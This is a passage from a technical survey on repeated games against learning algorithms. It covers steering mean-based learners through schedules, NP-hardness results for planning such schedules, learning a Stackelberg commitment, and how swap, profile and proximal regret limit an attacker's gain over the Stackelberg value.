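The schedule in this game was easy to find by hand. For other games, Deng and colleagues turn the search for the best schedule into a control problem, where the task is to steer a system whose state changes in a known way. The state starts at the origin and lists the cumulative payoff of each of the learner's N actions, divided by T. The space of possible states divides into N regions, one for each action. While the state is in an action's region, that action has the highest cumulative payoff and the learner plays it.

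The attacker's plan is a list of steps. In each step, the attacker plays one mixed strategy for some fraction of the game, which moves the state in a straight line. If a step would cross into another region, the attacker splits it at the boundary. Each step earns the attacker the payoff of its strategy against the learner's action in that region, and the value of the plan is the sum of these payoffs, weighted by the duration of each step.

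In the 2-by-3 game, Right's total is always 0, so the state consists of Left's total and Mid's total. Top moves the state by (0.01, −1) per unit of time, and Bottom moves it by (−1, 1).

| Region | Where it lies | Top pays the attacker | Bottom pays the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left's total is at least 0 and at least Mid's | 0 | 0 |
| Mid | Mid's total is at least 0 and at least Left's | −2 | −2 |
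| Right | Both totals are at most 0 | −2 | 2 |

The attack above goes from (0, 0) to (0.005, −0.5) through Left's region. It then turns back, enters Right's region at (0, −0.495) and crosses it to (−0.495, 0), where Mid's region begins.

No other path does better in this game. While the state is in Right's region, Bottom raises Mid's total by 1 and gives the attacker a payoff of 2, and Top does the reverse, so the attacker's payoff there is exactly twice the net rise in Mid's total. Mid takes the lead if its total rises above 0, so the rise can be no larger than the amount by which the attacker lowered Mid's total while Left was ahead. Preparing for 0.495 units of profitable time takes 0.505 units, which leaves no time over, so the attacker's payoff is at most 2 × 0.495 = 0.99.

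Let U* be the highest value that any plan can reach or approach. Deng and colleagues prove two things about it.

- For any ε > 0, the attacker has a schedule, fixed before the game starts, that earns at least (U* − ε)T − o(T) against every mean-based learner. It simply plays each strategy in the plan for the planned share of the rounds. Randomness moves the learner's actual totals away from the plan by an amount of order √(T log T), which becomes negligible compared with T, so the learner nearly always plays the intended action.
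- No fixed schedule can guarantee more than (U* + ε)T + o(T) against every mean-based learner. The proof constructs a learner that considers all the actions whose totals are close to the highest and plays the one that is worst for the attacker.

The upper limit applies to what an attacker can guarantee against all mean-based learners at once. An attacker who knows a particular learner's exact rule might earn more from it.

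Both results depend on the learner's totals almost determining its next action, which is not true of every no-regret rule. The lower bound also requires care at the boundaries between regions, where two actions tie. Suppose the attacker in the 2-by-3 game mixed its moves from the start, playing Top about 99% of the time for the first 5,050 rounds. In theory this gives the same result as playing Top first and Bottom afterwards, but it keeps Left and Right tied throughout, and the attacker would lose nearly 2 points per round if the learner chose Right. Playing Top first keeps Left clearly ahead. A proof in *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (2024) handles ties more generally by having the attacker insert short extra steps that make each intended action strictly the best. Such steps exist whenever none of the learner's actions is weakly dominated, the same condition as in the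 theorem on the Stackelberg value.

### The conjecture about the best path

Three facts simplify the control problem. Only the differences between totals matter, so N − 1 numbers are enough for N actions. An attacker can replace consecutive steps in the same region with one step that plays their average. Scaling a path does not change its average payoff, so the attacker can also use a path from some state P to a multiple λP, with λ ≥ 1, and repeat it, scaling it by λ each time.

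Deng and colleagues conjectured that the best value always comes from one of two simple kinds of path. Both have at most N steps, each in a different region. The first kind starts at the origin, while the second leads from some P to λP and can be repeated. The attack on the 2-by-3 game is of the first kind, since it has two steps once we combine the moves within Left's region.

The conjecture appears to be still open. A proof would be useful because, if N steps always sufficed, there would be only finitely many sequences of regions to try, and the best path from the origin through each sequence can be found quickly by linear programming. A large game could still have far too many sequences to try, so the conjecture is compatible with *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman, 2025), which proves that no efficient method finds a near-optimal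 schedule in every game unless P = NP. In October 2026, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis listed as unsolved the related question of when a repeating schedule of manageable length is nearly optimal in a game without a fixed end.

*Contracting with a Learning Agent* (Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues, 2024) gives a complete answer for one family of games, in which an employer repeatedly offers a worker a share of the proceeds of a project. The employer is the attacker and the worker is a mean-based learner. In one of the paper's examples, a successful project is worth 1 and the worker has three levels of effort.

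| Effort | Cost to the worker | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Medium | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| High | 1/2 | 1 |

If the employer offers the same share in every round, it can earn at most 1/3 per round, for instance by offering just over 2/3 and getting high effort. Suppose it does this for half the game and then offers nothing. At the switch, medium and high effort have each earned the worker a total of about T/12. High effort then loses 1/2 per round and medium effort only 1/6, so the worker drops to medium effort and stays there, because the total for medium effort doesn't fall to zero until the end of the game. The employer gets half a project per round without paying in the second half and averages 5/12 per round over the game, 25% more than with a constant share.

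Guruganesh and colleagues call this a free-fall contract. They prove that when the employer can only offer shares of the proceeds, a free-fall contract with a suitable share and switching time is optimal and easy to compute. The worker passes through each level of effort at most once, from high to low, as in the first kind of path in the conjecture. When the employer can use more complicated contracts, free-fall contracts are not always optimal, and the general problem remains open.

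Their results also show that steering need not hurt the learner. In some contract games, both the employer and the worker do better under the employer's best changing contract than under its best fixed one.

### Conditions for steering

The attacker prepares early and gains later, so its plan depends on the learner continuing to follow the same rule. Suppose the learner in the 2-by-3 game evaluates its actions using only the last 100 rounds. After about 50 rounds of Bottom, enough of the first half has dropped out of that window for the learner to prefer Mid. An attacker who kept to the original schedule would gain about 100 points and then lose 2 per round until the end, finishing about 9,800 points down. An attacker who watched the learner could stop sooner, but it would have spent half the game preparing for a planned gain that it did not get.

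The attacker also needs to know when the game will end. If the 2-by-3 game stops after 5,000 rounds, the attack on fictitious play has gained nothing. If the game continues beyond 10,000 rounds, playing Bottom would soon make the learner switch to Mid. The attacker can protect its gains by alternating Top and Bottom, but it would need 495,000 rounds of Top before it could repeat the attack, because Left is now 4,950 points behind and catches up by only 0.01 for each round of Top.

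Guruganesh and colleagues prove that this problem is general in contract games. Suppose the employer knows only that the game will end between time T and some multiple of T. However small the percentage by which the employer hopes to beat its best fixed contract, if the multiple is large enough, no schedule, even a randomised one, guarantees that improvement for every possible ending. With a narrower range, the employer keeps some advantage, which shrinks as the range widens. The worker can use standard no-regret rules without knowing the length of the game.

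## What an attacker must know and compute

The attack on the 2-by-3 game needs only one switch from Top to Bottom, which is easy to find by hand. In a larger game, an attacker may know both payoff tables and the learner's exact rule and still be unable to work out the best schedule in a reasonable time. An attacker who doesn't know the learner's payoffs has to discover them by playing, and a learner that remembers the whole game can be slow to reveal them.

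### The size of the search

Fictitious play and multiplicative weights with a fixed step size choose each move from cumulative payoffs, which depend only on how many times the attacker has played each action. An attacker can therefore find the best schedule of single actions by working backwards from the last round, recording the most it can still win for every combination of counts. With two actions and 10,000 rounds there are about 50 million combinations, which an ordinary computer can handle quickly. With three actions there are about 170 billion, and with ten there are about 3 × 10^33, which is too many to compute.

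A method is called efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, which here means the size of the payoff tables and the number of rounds. Working backwards is efficient when the number of attacker actions is fixed, but not when it grows with the game, so the hardness results below all concern games that get larger as T grows.

Each result relies on a reduction, a procedure that turns any instance of a known NP-hard problem into a game whose best schedules give the answer. A problem is NP-hard if an efficient method for solving it would give an efficient method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists (P ≠ NP).

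### From round trips to travelling salesmen

*Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners* gives the earliest result, which concerns fictitious play. It uses the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which asks whether a network of one-way roads allows a round trip that visits every town exactly once. The attacker's actions are the roads, and the learner's actions include the towns. The attacker scores a point when it plays a road that leaves the town the learner is playing. A road from X to Y gives the learner a point for playing Y and a penalty for playing X, so the learner moves to Y, and the attacker needs a road leaving Y to score again.

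Each town also has a trap action, which pays the attacker nothing and gains 0.85 points whenever the attacker takes a road out of that town. If the attacker returns to a town too early, a trap takes the lead before the game ends and the attacker misses a point. With n towns and n + 1 rounds, the attacker can score in every round only if the round trip exists.

However, an attacker who cannot solve this problem may lose only one point in the whole game, and fictitious play is not a no-regret rule. In 2025, Assos and colleagues removed both limitations by proving hardness against multiplicative weights. They start from a travelling salesman problem in which every distance is 1 or 2, where it is NP-hard even to guarantee a tour within about 0.2% of the shortest length. A tour of n cities has a length between n and 2n, so a 0.2% error is proportional to n, and the reduction turns it into a loss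 proportional to T.

Their theorem states that, for some constant c > 0, unless P = NP, no efficient method can always get within cT points of the best sequence of single actions. The step size can be as small as T^(−0.99), so the result covers learners that change very slowly. At a step size of zero, the learner never changes and planning is easy. The number of actions only has to grow as an arbitrarily small positive power of T.

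### Activating and harvesting vertices

This left open whether other learning rules are easier to plan against, and whether an attacker could avoid the difficulty by playing mixed strategies. Mixing does help an attacker that commits to one strategy. If it knows both payoff tables, it can compute its Stackelberg strategy efficiently by solving one linear program for each learner action. But Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis proved in 2026 that planning a whole schedule remains hard even with mixing, and that the difficulty extends to a broad class of mean-based learners.

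The reduction starts from a graph, which is a set of vertices with edges joining some of them. An independent set is a group of vertices with no edge between any two of them. In a graph with vertices A, B and C and edges AB and BC, the largest independent set is A and C.

The attacker has one Setup action, plus an Activate action and a Harvest action for each vertex. The learner has a Neutral action that always gives it a payoff of 0, a reward action for each vertex, and an alarm action for each vertex and each edge. The attacker scores a point only when it harvests a vertex while the learner plays that vertex's reward action. The learner's payoffs for the three-vertex graph are as follows.

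| Attacker plays | Reward action of vertex v | Alarm of v | Alarm of an edge at v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setup | −1/3 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| Activate v | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Harvest v | −1 | 0 | 0 |

Activating or harvesting one vertex does not change the totals for another vertex's reward action or alarm. With N vertices, Setup gives −1/N for reward actions and −3/(2N) for alarms.

Suppose the learner uses fictitious play and the game lasts 9,000 rounds. The attacker can use the first 7,000 like this.

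| Phase | Rounds | A's reward action | C's reward action | Highest alarm | Attacker's winnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setup | 3,000 | −1,000 | −1,000 | −1,500 | 0 |
| Activate A | 1,500 | 500 | −1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Harvest A | 500 | 0 | −1,000 | 0 | 500 |
| Activate C | 1,500 | 0 | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| Harvest C | 500 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |

Activation puts a vertex's reward action 500 points ahead of everything else. Each harvest then earns a point and reduces the lead by one. Activating A for longer would not help, because A's alarm would rise just as fast as its reward action.

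Suppose the attacker activates B instead of C. The activations of A and B both count toward the alarm of edge AB, so it stands at 1,500 while B's reward action stands at 500. The learner plays the alarm, and harvesting B earns nothing. The attacker could lower the alarm with more Setup, but Setup also lowers B's reward action. The two would be equal after 6,000 more rounds, at −1,500 each, and by then the learner would prefer Neutral.

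In general, an independent set of s vertices lets the attacker win about sT/(6N) points. The harder half of the proof shows that every schedule with high winnings contains a large independent set, even if the attacker mixes many actions in every round. Let the setup level be the number of Setup rounds so far divided by N. Apart from small errors, the learner plays v's reward action only under two conditions:

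- The attacker has activated v at least as many times as the setup level.
- The attacker has activated each neighbour of v at most half that many times.

Two neighbours cannot both meet these conditions at the same moment, but they might at different moments, because more Setup raises the level and makes an old activation count for less. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis therefore split the game into stretches in which the setup level rises from L to less than 1.5L. To allow for errors, they relax the two thresholds to 90% and 60% of the setup level. If a vertex v qualifies during a stretch, the attacker has activated it at least 0.9L times. For a neighbour to qualify in the same stretch, the attacker must have activated v fewer than 0.6 × 1.5L = 0.9L times, which is impossible. So the vertices that qualify within a stretch form an independent set.

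If the largest of these sets has s vertices, the attacker's total is at most 6sT/N plus a sublinear amount. The argument uses only the attacker's cumulative counts, and it also holds when mixed strategies make those counts fractional.

Dinur and Safra proved in 2005 that, for some fixed number r, it is NP-hard to distinguish graphs with an independent set of N/r vertices from graphs with none larger than N/(128r). In the game, the attacker can win about T/(6r) on the first kind of graph and at most about T/(21r) on the second. An efficient method that always came within T/(24r) of the best schedule would therefore distinguish the two kinds.

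Dinur and Safra's theorem also holds with any larger number in place of 128, if r is large enough. So unless P = NP, no efficient method can guarantee a fixed percentage, such as 1%, of the best schedule's winnings in every game.

| Year | Learner | What the attacker may play | Hard problem | Loss that efficient planning cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Fictitious play | Single actions | Hamiltonian cycle | 1 point in total |
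| 2025 | Multiplicative weights | Single actions | Travelling salesman with distances 1 and 2 | Proportional to T |
| 2026 | Mean-based rules whose γ shrinks at least as fast as some power of T | Mixed strategies | Independent set | Proportional to T |

The 2026 result covers multiplicative weights and several other follow-the-regularized-leader rules, including the one with a Euclidean penalty, at suitable step sizes. The attacker may know the rule and use a planning method designed for it.

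### How much protection this gives a learner

These theorems are little reassurance to a learner's owner, because they show only that no efficient method works well in every game, and an attacker only has to do well in the game it is playing. The attacker can compute its Stackelberg strategy and play a version of it without further planning. If it knows the learner's rule and payoffs, it can also simulate the learner, try thousands of simple schedules and use the best one. In the 2-by-3 game, a schedule with a single switch earned far more than the Stackelberg value.

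In the graph games, committing to a fixed mixed strategy earns the attacker little. For every harvest, the strategy must include three activations and 2N rounds of Setup to keep the learner on the right reward action, so the Stackelberg value is 1/(2N + 4) per round. This value shrinks towards zero as the graph grows, while a good schedule for a graph with a large independent set still earns about 1/(6r). The difficulty of planning can therefore protect the learner in these games, but ordinary games are unlikely to contain such carefully balanced alarms.

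The hard games are also very long. The 2026 proof uses more than 6N^4 rounds for a graph of N vertices to make the error terms negligible, which is over 600 million rounds when N is 100. Standard software can usually find the largest independent set in a graph of that size quickly. Shorter games may also be hard, but the proof does not show this.

Some kinds of game are known to be easy to plan for, including zero-sum games, contracts that share a project's proceeds and several kinds of auction. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis cite work by Masoumian and Wright on learners with bounded memory, and by Brown, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden on learners that follow projected gradients. The projected-gradient result requires the attacker's payoff to depend almost entirely on the learner's current strategy.

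An attacker can also efficiently compute an upper limit on its winnings. In *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?*, Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli (2023) give a linear program for the highest average payoff an attacker can get against any no-regret learner. They prove that some no-regret learner allows this payoff, but a common learning rule may allow far less, as in this game.

| | Left | Mid | Right |
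|---|---|---|---|
| Top | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (3, 0) |
| Bottom | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |

The attacker reaches the limit of 2 if it plays Top and Bottom equally often and the learner answers Top with Right and Bottom with Mid. The learner then averages 1/2, the same as it would have got from always playing Left or Mid, so its regret is zero. But Right always gives the learner a payoff of 0, and a mean-based learner almost never plays it. Against such a learner the attacker can average no more than 1, which is the Stackelberg value.

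Nobody yet knows whether planning stays hard when payoffs are slightly random. Some problems are hard only for finely tuned inputs and become easy with a little noise. The graph games are finely tuned, since the right reward action leads by only T/(6N) points at the start of each harvest. Adding a random amount between −τ and τ to every payoff can shift an action's total by up to τT, so with 1,000 vertices, noise of 0.0002 per payoff could erase the lead. That would break the proof, but an attacker would still have to plan for the altered game, which might be just as hard. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis list as open questions how much noise can be added while planning stays hard, and whether efficient planning becomes possible beyond that point.

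### Finding the best commitment without the learner's payoffs

To compute its Stackelberg strategy, the attacker needs the learner's payoffs. This knowledge is often valuable. Brown and colleagues consider two players who both use rules with sublinear swap regret. They prove that in almost every game without a Nash equilibrium in single actions, at least one player could gain an amount proportional to T by switching to its Stackelberg strategy. ("Almost every" excludes special cases such as zero-sum games, which small random changes to the payoffs would destroy.)

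Earlier methods for finding the strategy assume that the attacker can name any mixed strategy and immediately see the learner's best response. The number of queries they need is polynomial in the size of the game, unless some responses are best only against a tiny share of the attacker's strategies. Each query takes many more rounds if the learner averages over the whole history. An attacker that has played Top 1,000 times needs 1,000 rounds of Bottom to see the response to an even mix of the two. It then needs 8,000 rounds of Top to see the response to 90% Top. Going back to an even mix takes another 8,000 rounds, and returning to 90% takes 72,000.

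Brown and colleagues build a family of games in which the attacker cannot avoid this burden. The attacker has actions numbered 1 to M. For each number j, the learner has two actions, Accept j and Decline j. When the attacker plays j, one of these pays the learner 1 and the other pays 0, and the attacker does not know which. The attacker earns j/M if it plays j and the learner accepts j, and nothing otherwise. It therefore wants to find the highest number the learner will accept.

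The learner also has a hedge for each pair of numbers, which gives it a payoff of 2/3 if the attacker plays either number in the pair. A learner using fictitious play prefers to accept or decline j only if the attacker has played j at least twice as often as every other number. Otherwise some hedge has a higher total payoff, and the learner's choice reveals nothing about j. The attacker therefore needs one round to test the first number, two for the next, then four, eight and so on. Testing 30 numbers takes more than a billion rounds. Brown and colleagues prove that the attacker also needs exponentially many rounds against a particular mean-based no-regret rule.

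A learner with sublinear swap regret reveals its preferences much sooner in the same games. While the attacker keeps playing j, a learner that hedges earns 1/3 of a point less per round than it would from the better of Accept j and Decline j. Swap regret counts this loss separately for each hedge, so gains from other actions cannot offset it. Gains from earlier rounds in which the same hedge was useful may partly offset it, but Brown and colleagues show that these gains are limited. The rounds the attacker needs to test every number are at most proportional to M³ times the learner's bound on swap regret.

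A rule with low swap regret thus prevents an attacker from getting much more than the Stackelberg value, but can make that value easier to reach. The payoffs of mean-based learners can take longer to discover, but an attacker who already knows them may be able to get far more from these learners. This tradeoff does not apply to every rule that forgets quickly. Brown and colleagues show that polynomially many rounds are also enough to reach the Stackelberg value against learners whose regret stays low over every stretch of the game, such as online gradient descent, provided the attacker does not need too many queries.

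### Settling for a local optimum

If large changes of strategy are difficult, an attacker can make small ones. In *Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent*, Ananthakrishnan, Dagan and Yang (2025) look for a strategy that no small change would improve by much. They require that no strategy within distance δ raise the attacker's payoff by more than εδ, assuming the learner best responds.

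The attacker shifts its average play a little at a time and watches for changes in the learner's response. Within a region where the response stays the same, the attacker's payoff changes smoothly, so the attacker can keep moving in the best direction. The payoff may jump at a boundary where the learner switches responses. When the attacker can no longer improve within one region, it searches for the neighbouring regions and moves to a better one if it can.

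The number of rounds is polynomial in the size of the game but exponential in 1/ε, and Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that an exponential dependence is unavoidable. They also assume that the boundaries between regions are well separated and that every region contains a strategy that gives each attacker action at least some minimum probability. They use small random changes to the payoffs to justify treating badly arranged games as exceptional.

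A local optimum can be much worse than the Stackelberg strategy. In the 2-by-2 game from the first section, an attacker who always plays Top gets 1 per round. If it occasionally plays Bottom, the learner still answers with Left and the attacker's payoff falls. Always playing Top is therefore a local optimum, and a local search that starts there stays there, even though the Stackelberg value is 2.5. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that in security games, where a defender divides its protection among several targets, every local optimum is as good as the global one.

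### Using knowledge of the learning rule

An attacker may be able to avoid slow exploration if it knows how the learner updates. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025), in *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, prove that when the learner's payoffs are unknown, no single method reaches the Stackelberg value against every no-regret learner. But if the attacker knows enough about the update rule, it can first estimate the payoffs from the learner's behaviour and then commit to a strategy. That strategy should leave a margin for error, because a small mistake near the boundary between two responses could make the learner switch to one that is much worse for the attacker.

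If a learner uses multiplicative weights, an attacker who knows the step size and can see the learner's probabilities can infer differences between its payoffs. The odds between two of the learner's actions depend only on the difference between their cumulative payoffs, multiplied by the step size. In the first section's example, each point doubles an action's weight. A round of Top moved the odds of Left against Right from 1:1 to 2:1, so Left is one point better against Top. A later round of Bottom moved the odds from 4:1 to 2:1, so Right is one point better against Bottom. The attacker needs to know only these two differences about the learner's payoffs to compute its own Stackelberg strategy.

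Usually the attacker sees only the actions that the learner draws. With a step size of 0.01, a single round changes the odds by about 1%, so the attacker would have to repeat an action for perhaps a few hundred rounds before the effect became clear. That still takes far fewer rounds than doubling the length of the game for every new action it tests.

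## Learning rules that limit an attacker's gain

The difficulty of planning an attack protects a learner only in games where simple schedules earn the attacker little. A learner can limit the attacker's gain in every game by keeping its swap regret sublinear. Over T rounds, the attacker then earns at most T times the Stackelberg value, plus a term sublinear in T. The learner does not need to know the attacker's payoffs.

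### Why low swap regret caps the attacker

Deng and colleagues proved this result. The version below also shows how the attacker's gain depends on swap regret. Let V be the Stackelberg value.

1. Sort the T rounds by the learner's action. For each action b, let n(b) be the number of rounds in which the learner played b, and let α(b) be the attacker's average play in those rounds.
2. If b is a best response to α(b), the attacker averages at most V in those rounds, because V is the most it can get from any strategy and a best response to it.
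3. If b is not a best response, the learner would have gained some amount g(b) per round by playing the best substitute. The swap regret is the sum of n(b) × g(b) over all actions.
4. The attacker can exceed V in b's rounds by at most C × g(b), where C depends only on the payoff table. This is because the conditions that make b a best response are linear. If α(b) misses them by g(b), a strategy that meets them lies within a distance proportional to g(b), and that strategy earns the attacker at most V. (If no strategy makes b a best response, g(b) always exceeds some positive number, and a large enough C covers the excess.)
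5. Adding up the rounds, the attacker's total is at most VT + C × (swap regret).

If the learner randomises, each round counts towards each action in proportion to that action's probability. Deng and colleagues' proof is shorter because it treats the smallest positive g(b) as fixed. But that value depends on the attacker's play and could shrink as the game gets longer, so the version above needs step 4.

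In the 2-by-3 game from the section on steering, V is 0 and C is 2, so the attacker can win at most twice the learner's swap regret. Fictitious play had a swap regret of 4,950 because it played Right instead of Mid for about half the game, and the attack won 9,898 points, just under the bound of 9,900. Ordinary regret did not reflect this loss because the points Mid would have lost in the first half cancel those it would have gained in the second.

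With only two actions, such a cancellation is impossible. Replacing every Left with Right gives the same result as always playing Right, so the gain from that swap is the learner's ordinary regret against Right. Likewise, the gain from replacing every Right with Left is its regret against Left. Making both replacements at once gains the sum of the two. A no-regret rule keeps both regrets from growing in proportion to T, so it also has low swap regret and limits the attacker to the Stackelberg value.

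### No weaker condition is enough

Mansour, Mohri and colleagues (2022) prove the converse in *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games*. If a learner's rule has swap regret R on some sequence of payoffs, there is a game in which an attacker can beat the Stackelberg value by R/2.

The game is built from the swap that would have gained the learner R. The attacker's moves can reproduce the bad sequence of payoffs, and the attacker's payoff in each round is half of what the learner would gain from the swap. Playing the bad sequence therefore earns the attacker R/2. Committing to a fixed strategy earns it at most 0, because a learner that best responds has nothing to gain from any swap. The 2-by-3 game has the same design, except that the attacker's payoffs against Right, 2 and −2, are twice what the learner would gain by switching to Mid.

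A rule with high swap regret may still be safe in the games its owner actually plays. For instance, it is safe in any zero-sum game if its ordinary regret is low. The constructed game may also give the attacker as many as 2^N actions when the learner has N.

### Converting a no-regret rule

Blum and Mansour's method runs a separate copy of a no-regret rule for each of the learner's N actions. The copy for action a learns what to play in place of a. Each round has four steps.

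1. Each copy produces a mixed strategy over all N actions. Let Q(a, b) be the probability that a's copy gives to b.
2. The learner finds probabilities p that these replacements leave unchanged, so that p(b) equals the sum of p(a) × Q(a, b) over all a. Such probabilities always exist.
3. The learner draws its action from p.
4. When the learner sees the payoffs of all the actions, it multiplies them by p(a) and passes them to a's copy.

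Step 2 makes drawing an action from p equivalent to drawing an action a from p and then drawing a replacement from a's copy, so the learner's expected payoff is the sum of the copies' payoffs. Each copy has low regret, so a's copy does nearly as well on its share of the game as any fixed substitute for a. Summed over all the copies, this means the learner does nearly as well as if it had replaced each action with its own best substitute.

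The attack on the 2-by-3 game, in which the attacker plays Top for 5,000 rounds and then Bottom for 5,000, shows how this works. To keep the arithmetic simple, each copy uses fictitious play on its own share, with the same tie-breaking as before. Fictitious play is not a no-regret rule, so the example illustrates the mechanism but not the guarantee.

| Round | Left's copy | Mid's copy | Right's copy | Learner plays | Attacker's average payoff |
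|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5,051 | Left | Left | Left | Left | 0 |
| 5,052 | Right | Left | Left | Left or Right, 1/2 each | 1 |
| 5,053 | Right | Left | Mid | Each action, 1/3 | 0 |
| 5,054–10,000 | Right | Mid | Mid | Mid | −2 |

Left's copy holds the totals from the first half, in which Mid is almost 5,000 points behind, so it responds to Bottom with Right, as the whole learner did in the original attack. But the learner never played Right in the first half, so Right's copy starts with empty totals, and they favor Mid after just one round of Bottom. An attacker who kept to the schedule would lose 9,893 points instead of winning 9,898.

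The method slows learning because each copy learns only from its own share of the game. For a learner with N actions playing T rounds, Mansour and colleagues give bounds of order √(T log N) for ordinary regret and √(TN log N) for swap regret, so the learner needs about N times as many rounds to bring average swap regret down to the same level. Leaving out constant factors, a learner with 100 actions needs about 46,000 rounds to bring its average ordinary regret down to 0.01, and 4.6 million to do the same for swap regret.

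### Very many actions

A factor of N is too large to be practical in a game like poker, where a pure strategy is a complete plan for every situation that might arise. Dagan and colleagues, and independently Peng and Rubinstein, published methods without this factor in 2024. These methods can keep swap regret low wherever ordinary regret can be kept low.

However, Cai, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Proximal Regret and Proximal Correlated Equilibria* that these methods need a number of rounds exponential in 1/ε, where ε is the target average swap regret. If that number is c^(1/ε) for some c, halving ε squares it, whereas with Blum and Mansour's method, halving ε only multiplies the number of rounds by four. Cai and colleagues also cite a 2024 lower bound showing that, even in games where players move in sequence, any method needs a number of rounds exponential in either 1/ε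 or the dimension of the problem.

### Learners with private types

In many games, the learner has private information, such as how much a bidder values the item on sale. A Bayesian game represents this information as a type, which is drawn at random in each round and hidden from the attacker. Mansour and colleagues show that the obvious approach of running a separate no-swap-regret rule for each type can fail.

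A small game shows why. The learner is equally likely to be type 1 or type 2.

| Learner's action | Pays the learner against Top | Pays the learner against Bottom | Pays the attacker if type 1 | Pays the attacker if type 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 0 | 1 against Top, 0 against Bottom | 0 |
| Right | 0 | 1 | 0 against Top, 1 against Bottom | 0 |
| Hedge (type 2 only) | 0.6 | 0.6 | – | 1 |

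The attacker wants type 1 to predict its move correctly and type 2 to choose Hedge. Type 2 will choose Hedge only if the attacker plays each of its two actions at least 40% of the time. The attacker's best commitment is therefore a 60–40 mix, which earns it 0.6 from type 1 and 1 from type 2. The Stackelberg value is the average of these payoffs, 0.8.

Now suppose the attacker alternates Top and Bottom, type 1 follows the pattern and type 2 always plays Hedge. Type 1 gets 1 in every round and cannot improve. Type 2 gets 0.6, while switching to Left or Right would average 0.5. Neither type has any swap regret, yet the attacker gets 1 per round. No single commitment could produce both responses, because type 1 plays as if it can predict each move and type 2 plays as if the attacker were tossing a coin. Each type can also keep its swap regret low against every opponent by playing this way only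 while the attacker alternates and otherwise using a standard no-swap-regret rule.

Mansour and colleagues therefore apply swaps to complete plans, which specify an action for each type. In the example, the learner alternates between the plans (Left, Hedge) and (Right, Hedge). Whenever it uses (Left, Hedge), the attacker plays Top, so switching to (Left, Left) would raise type 2's payoff by 0.4. Replacing (Right, Hedge) with (Right, Right) would raise it by the same amount, so the learner's regret averages 0.2 per round.

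The same mixed plan can be described in more than one way. If both types choose between Left and Right by coin toss, the learner could be mixing (Left, Left) with (Right, Right), or (Left, Right) with (Right, Left). A swap may replace each of these four plans differently, so the regret depends on which description is used. Polytope swap regret is the regret under the descriptions that make it smallest. Mansour and colleagues prove that if this quantity is sublinear, the attacker's total payoff is at most the Stackelberg value times the number of rounds, plus a sublinear term. But their method treats each plan as a separate action, and a learner with three actions and ten types has 59,049 plans.

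Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2025), in *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*, avoid this drawback with a measure called profile swap regret. It uses only a record of how often each type's actions coincided with each of the attacker's actions. They split this record into parts, each pairing one attacker strategy with one mixed plan, and add up how much the learner would have gained by best responding in each part. Profile swap regret is the smallest total across all such splits.

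Keeping profile swap regret sublinear is both necessary and sufficient to hold the attacker to the Stackelberg value. An efficient learning rule limits the attacker's excess over that value to order √(dT), where d is the dimension of the game. The learner can keep profile swap regret low even though computing it from a given record of play is NP-hard. The result assumes that the learner observes the attacker's strategies. If it sees only the payoff each of its own plans would have given, it needs low polytope swap regret.

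### Gradient descent and proximal regret

Controlling swap regret takes a lot of computation in large games, so Cai and colleagues study what a simpler rule, online gradient descent, achieves. It shifts the learner's mixed strategy slightly towards the actions that just earned higher payoffs, then moves the result to the nearest valid mixed strategy.

Their measure, proximal regret, compares the learner with a modified version of itself. Choose a function f that assigns a cost to every mixed strategy, and replace each strategy x that the learner played with the x′ that minimises

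f(x′) + ½ × (distance from x to x′)².

Proximal regret is how much the learner would have gained by making these replacements. If f allows only one strategy, every replacement is that strategy, and proximal regret reduces to ordinary regret.

Other choices of f detect the attack on the 2-by-3 game. Let f be 1/2 at Left, 0 at Mid and infinite everywhere else. Each action is mapped to the point that minimizes the sum of f and half the squared distance from that action, which is 1 between any two different pure actions. From Left, the sum is 1/2 for staying and 1 for moving to Mid, so Left stays. From Right, the sum is 1.5 for moving to Left and 1 for moving to Mid, so Mid replaces Right. The attack on fictitious play therefore causes proximal regret of 4,949 points.

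Cai and colleagues prove that gradient descent keeps proximal regret to order √T for every f simultaneously, with the same bound as for ordinary regret. Gradient descent must therefore resist this attack. If it has settled on Left when the attacker switches to Bottom, it moves probability directly from Left to Mid and never plays Right.

But low proximal regret does not guarantee low swap regret. A swap can move Rock's probability to Paper, Paper's to Scissors and Scissors' to Rock, but no choice of f produces this rotation. The result of Mansour and colleagues implies that low proximal regret alone cannot limit an attacker to the Stackelberg value in every game, and Cai and colleagues do not claim that gradient descent does so. They prove that optimistic gradient descent, a variant that converges faster when all players use it, has low proximal regret for convex f, but leave open whether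 this holds for every f.

### Rules that no other rule dominates

Capping the attacker's payoff does not necessarily maximise the learner's. *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* compares rules by what the learner earns when the attacker knows the rule and responds with its best schedule. One rule dominates another if the learner earns at least as much with it for all possible attacker payoffs, and earns more by an amount proportional to T for some. A rule is Pareto-optimal if no other rule dominates it.

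The analysis represents each rule by its menu, the set of long-run outcomes that an attacker can bring about. An outcome specifies how often each pair of actions occurs, and the attacker picks the outcome it likes best. The menu of a no-swap-regret rule contains the outcomes in which the attacker plays a fixed strategy and the learner best responds, along with mixtures of these outcomes. If none of the learner's actions is weakly dominated, all no-swap-regret rules have this menu, and the menu of every no-regret rule includes it. A regret standard stricter than no-swap-regret would therefore not restrict the attacker further in the long run.

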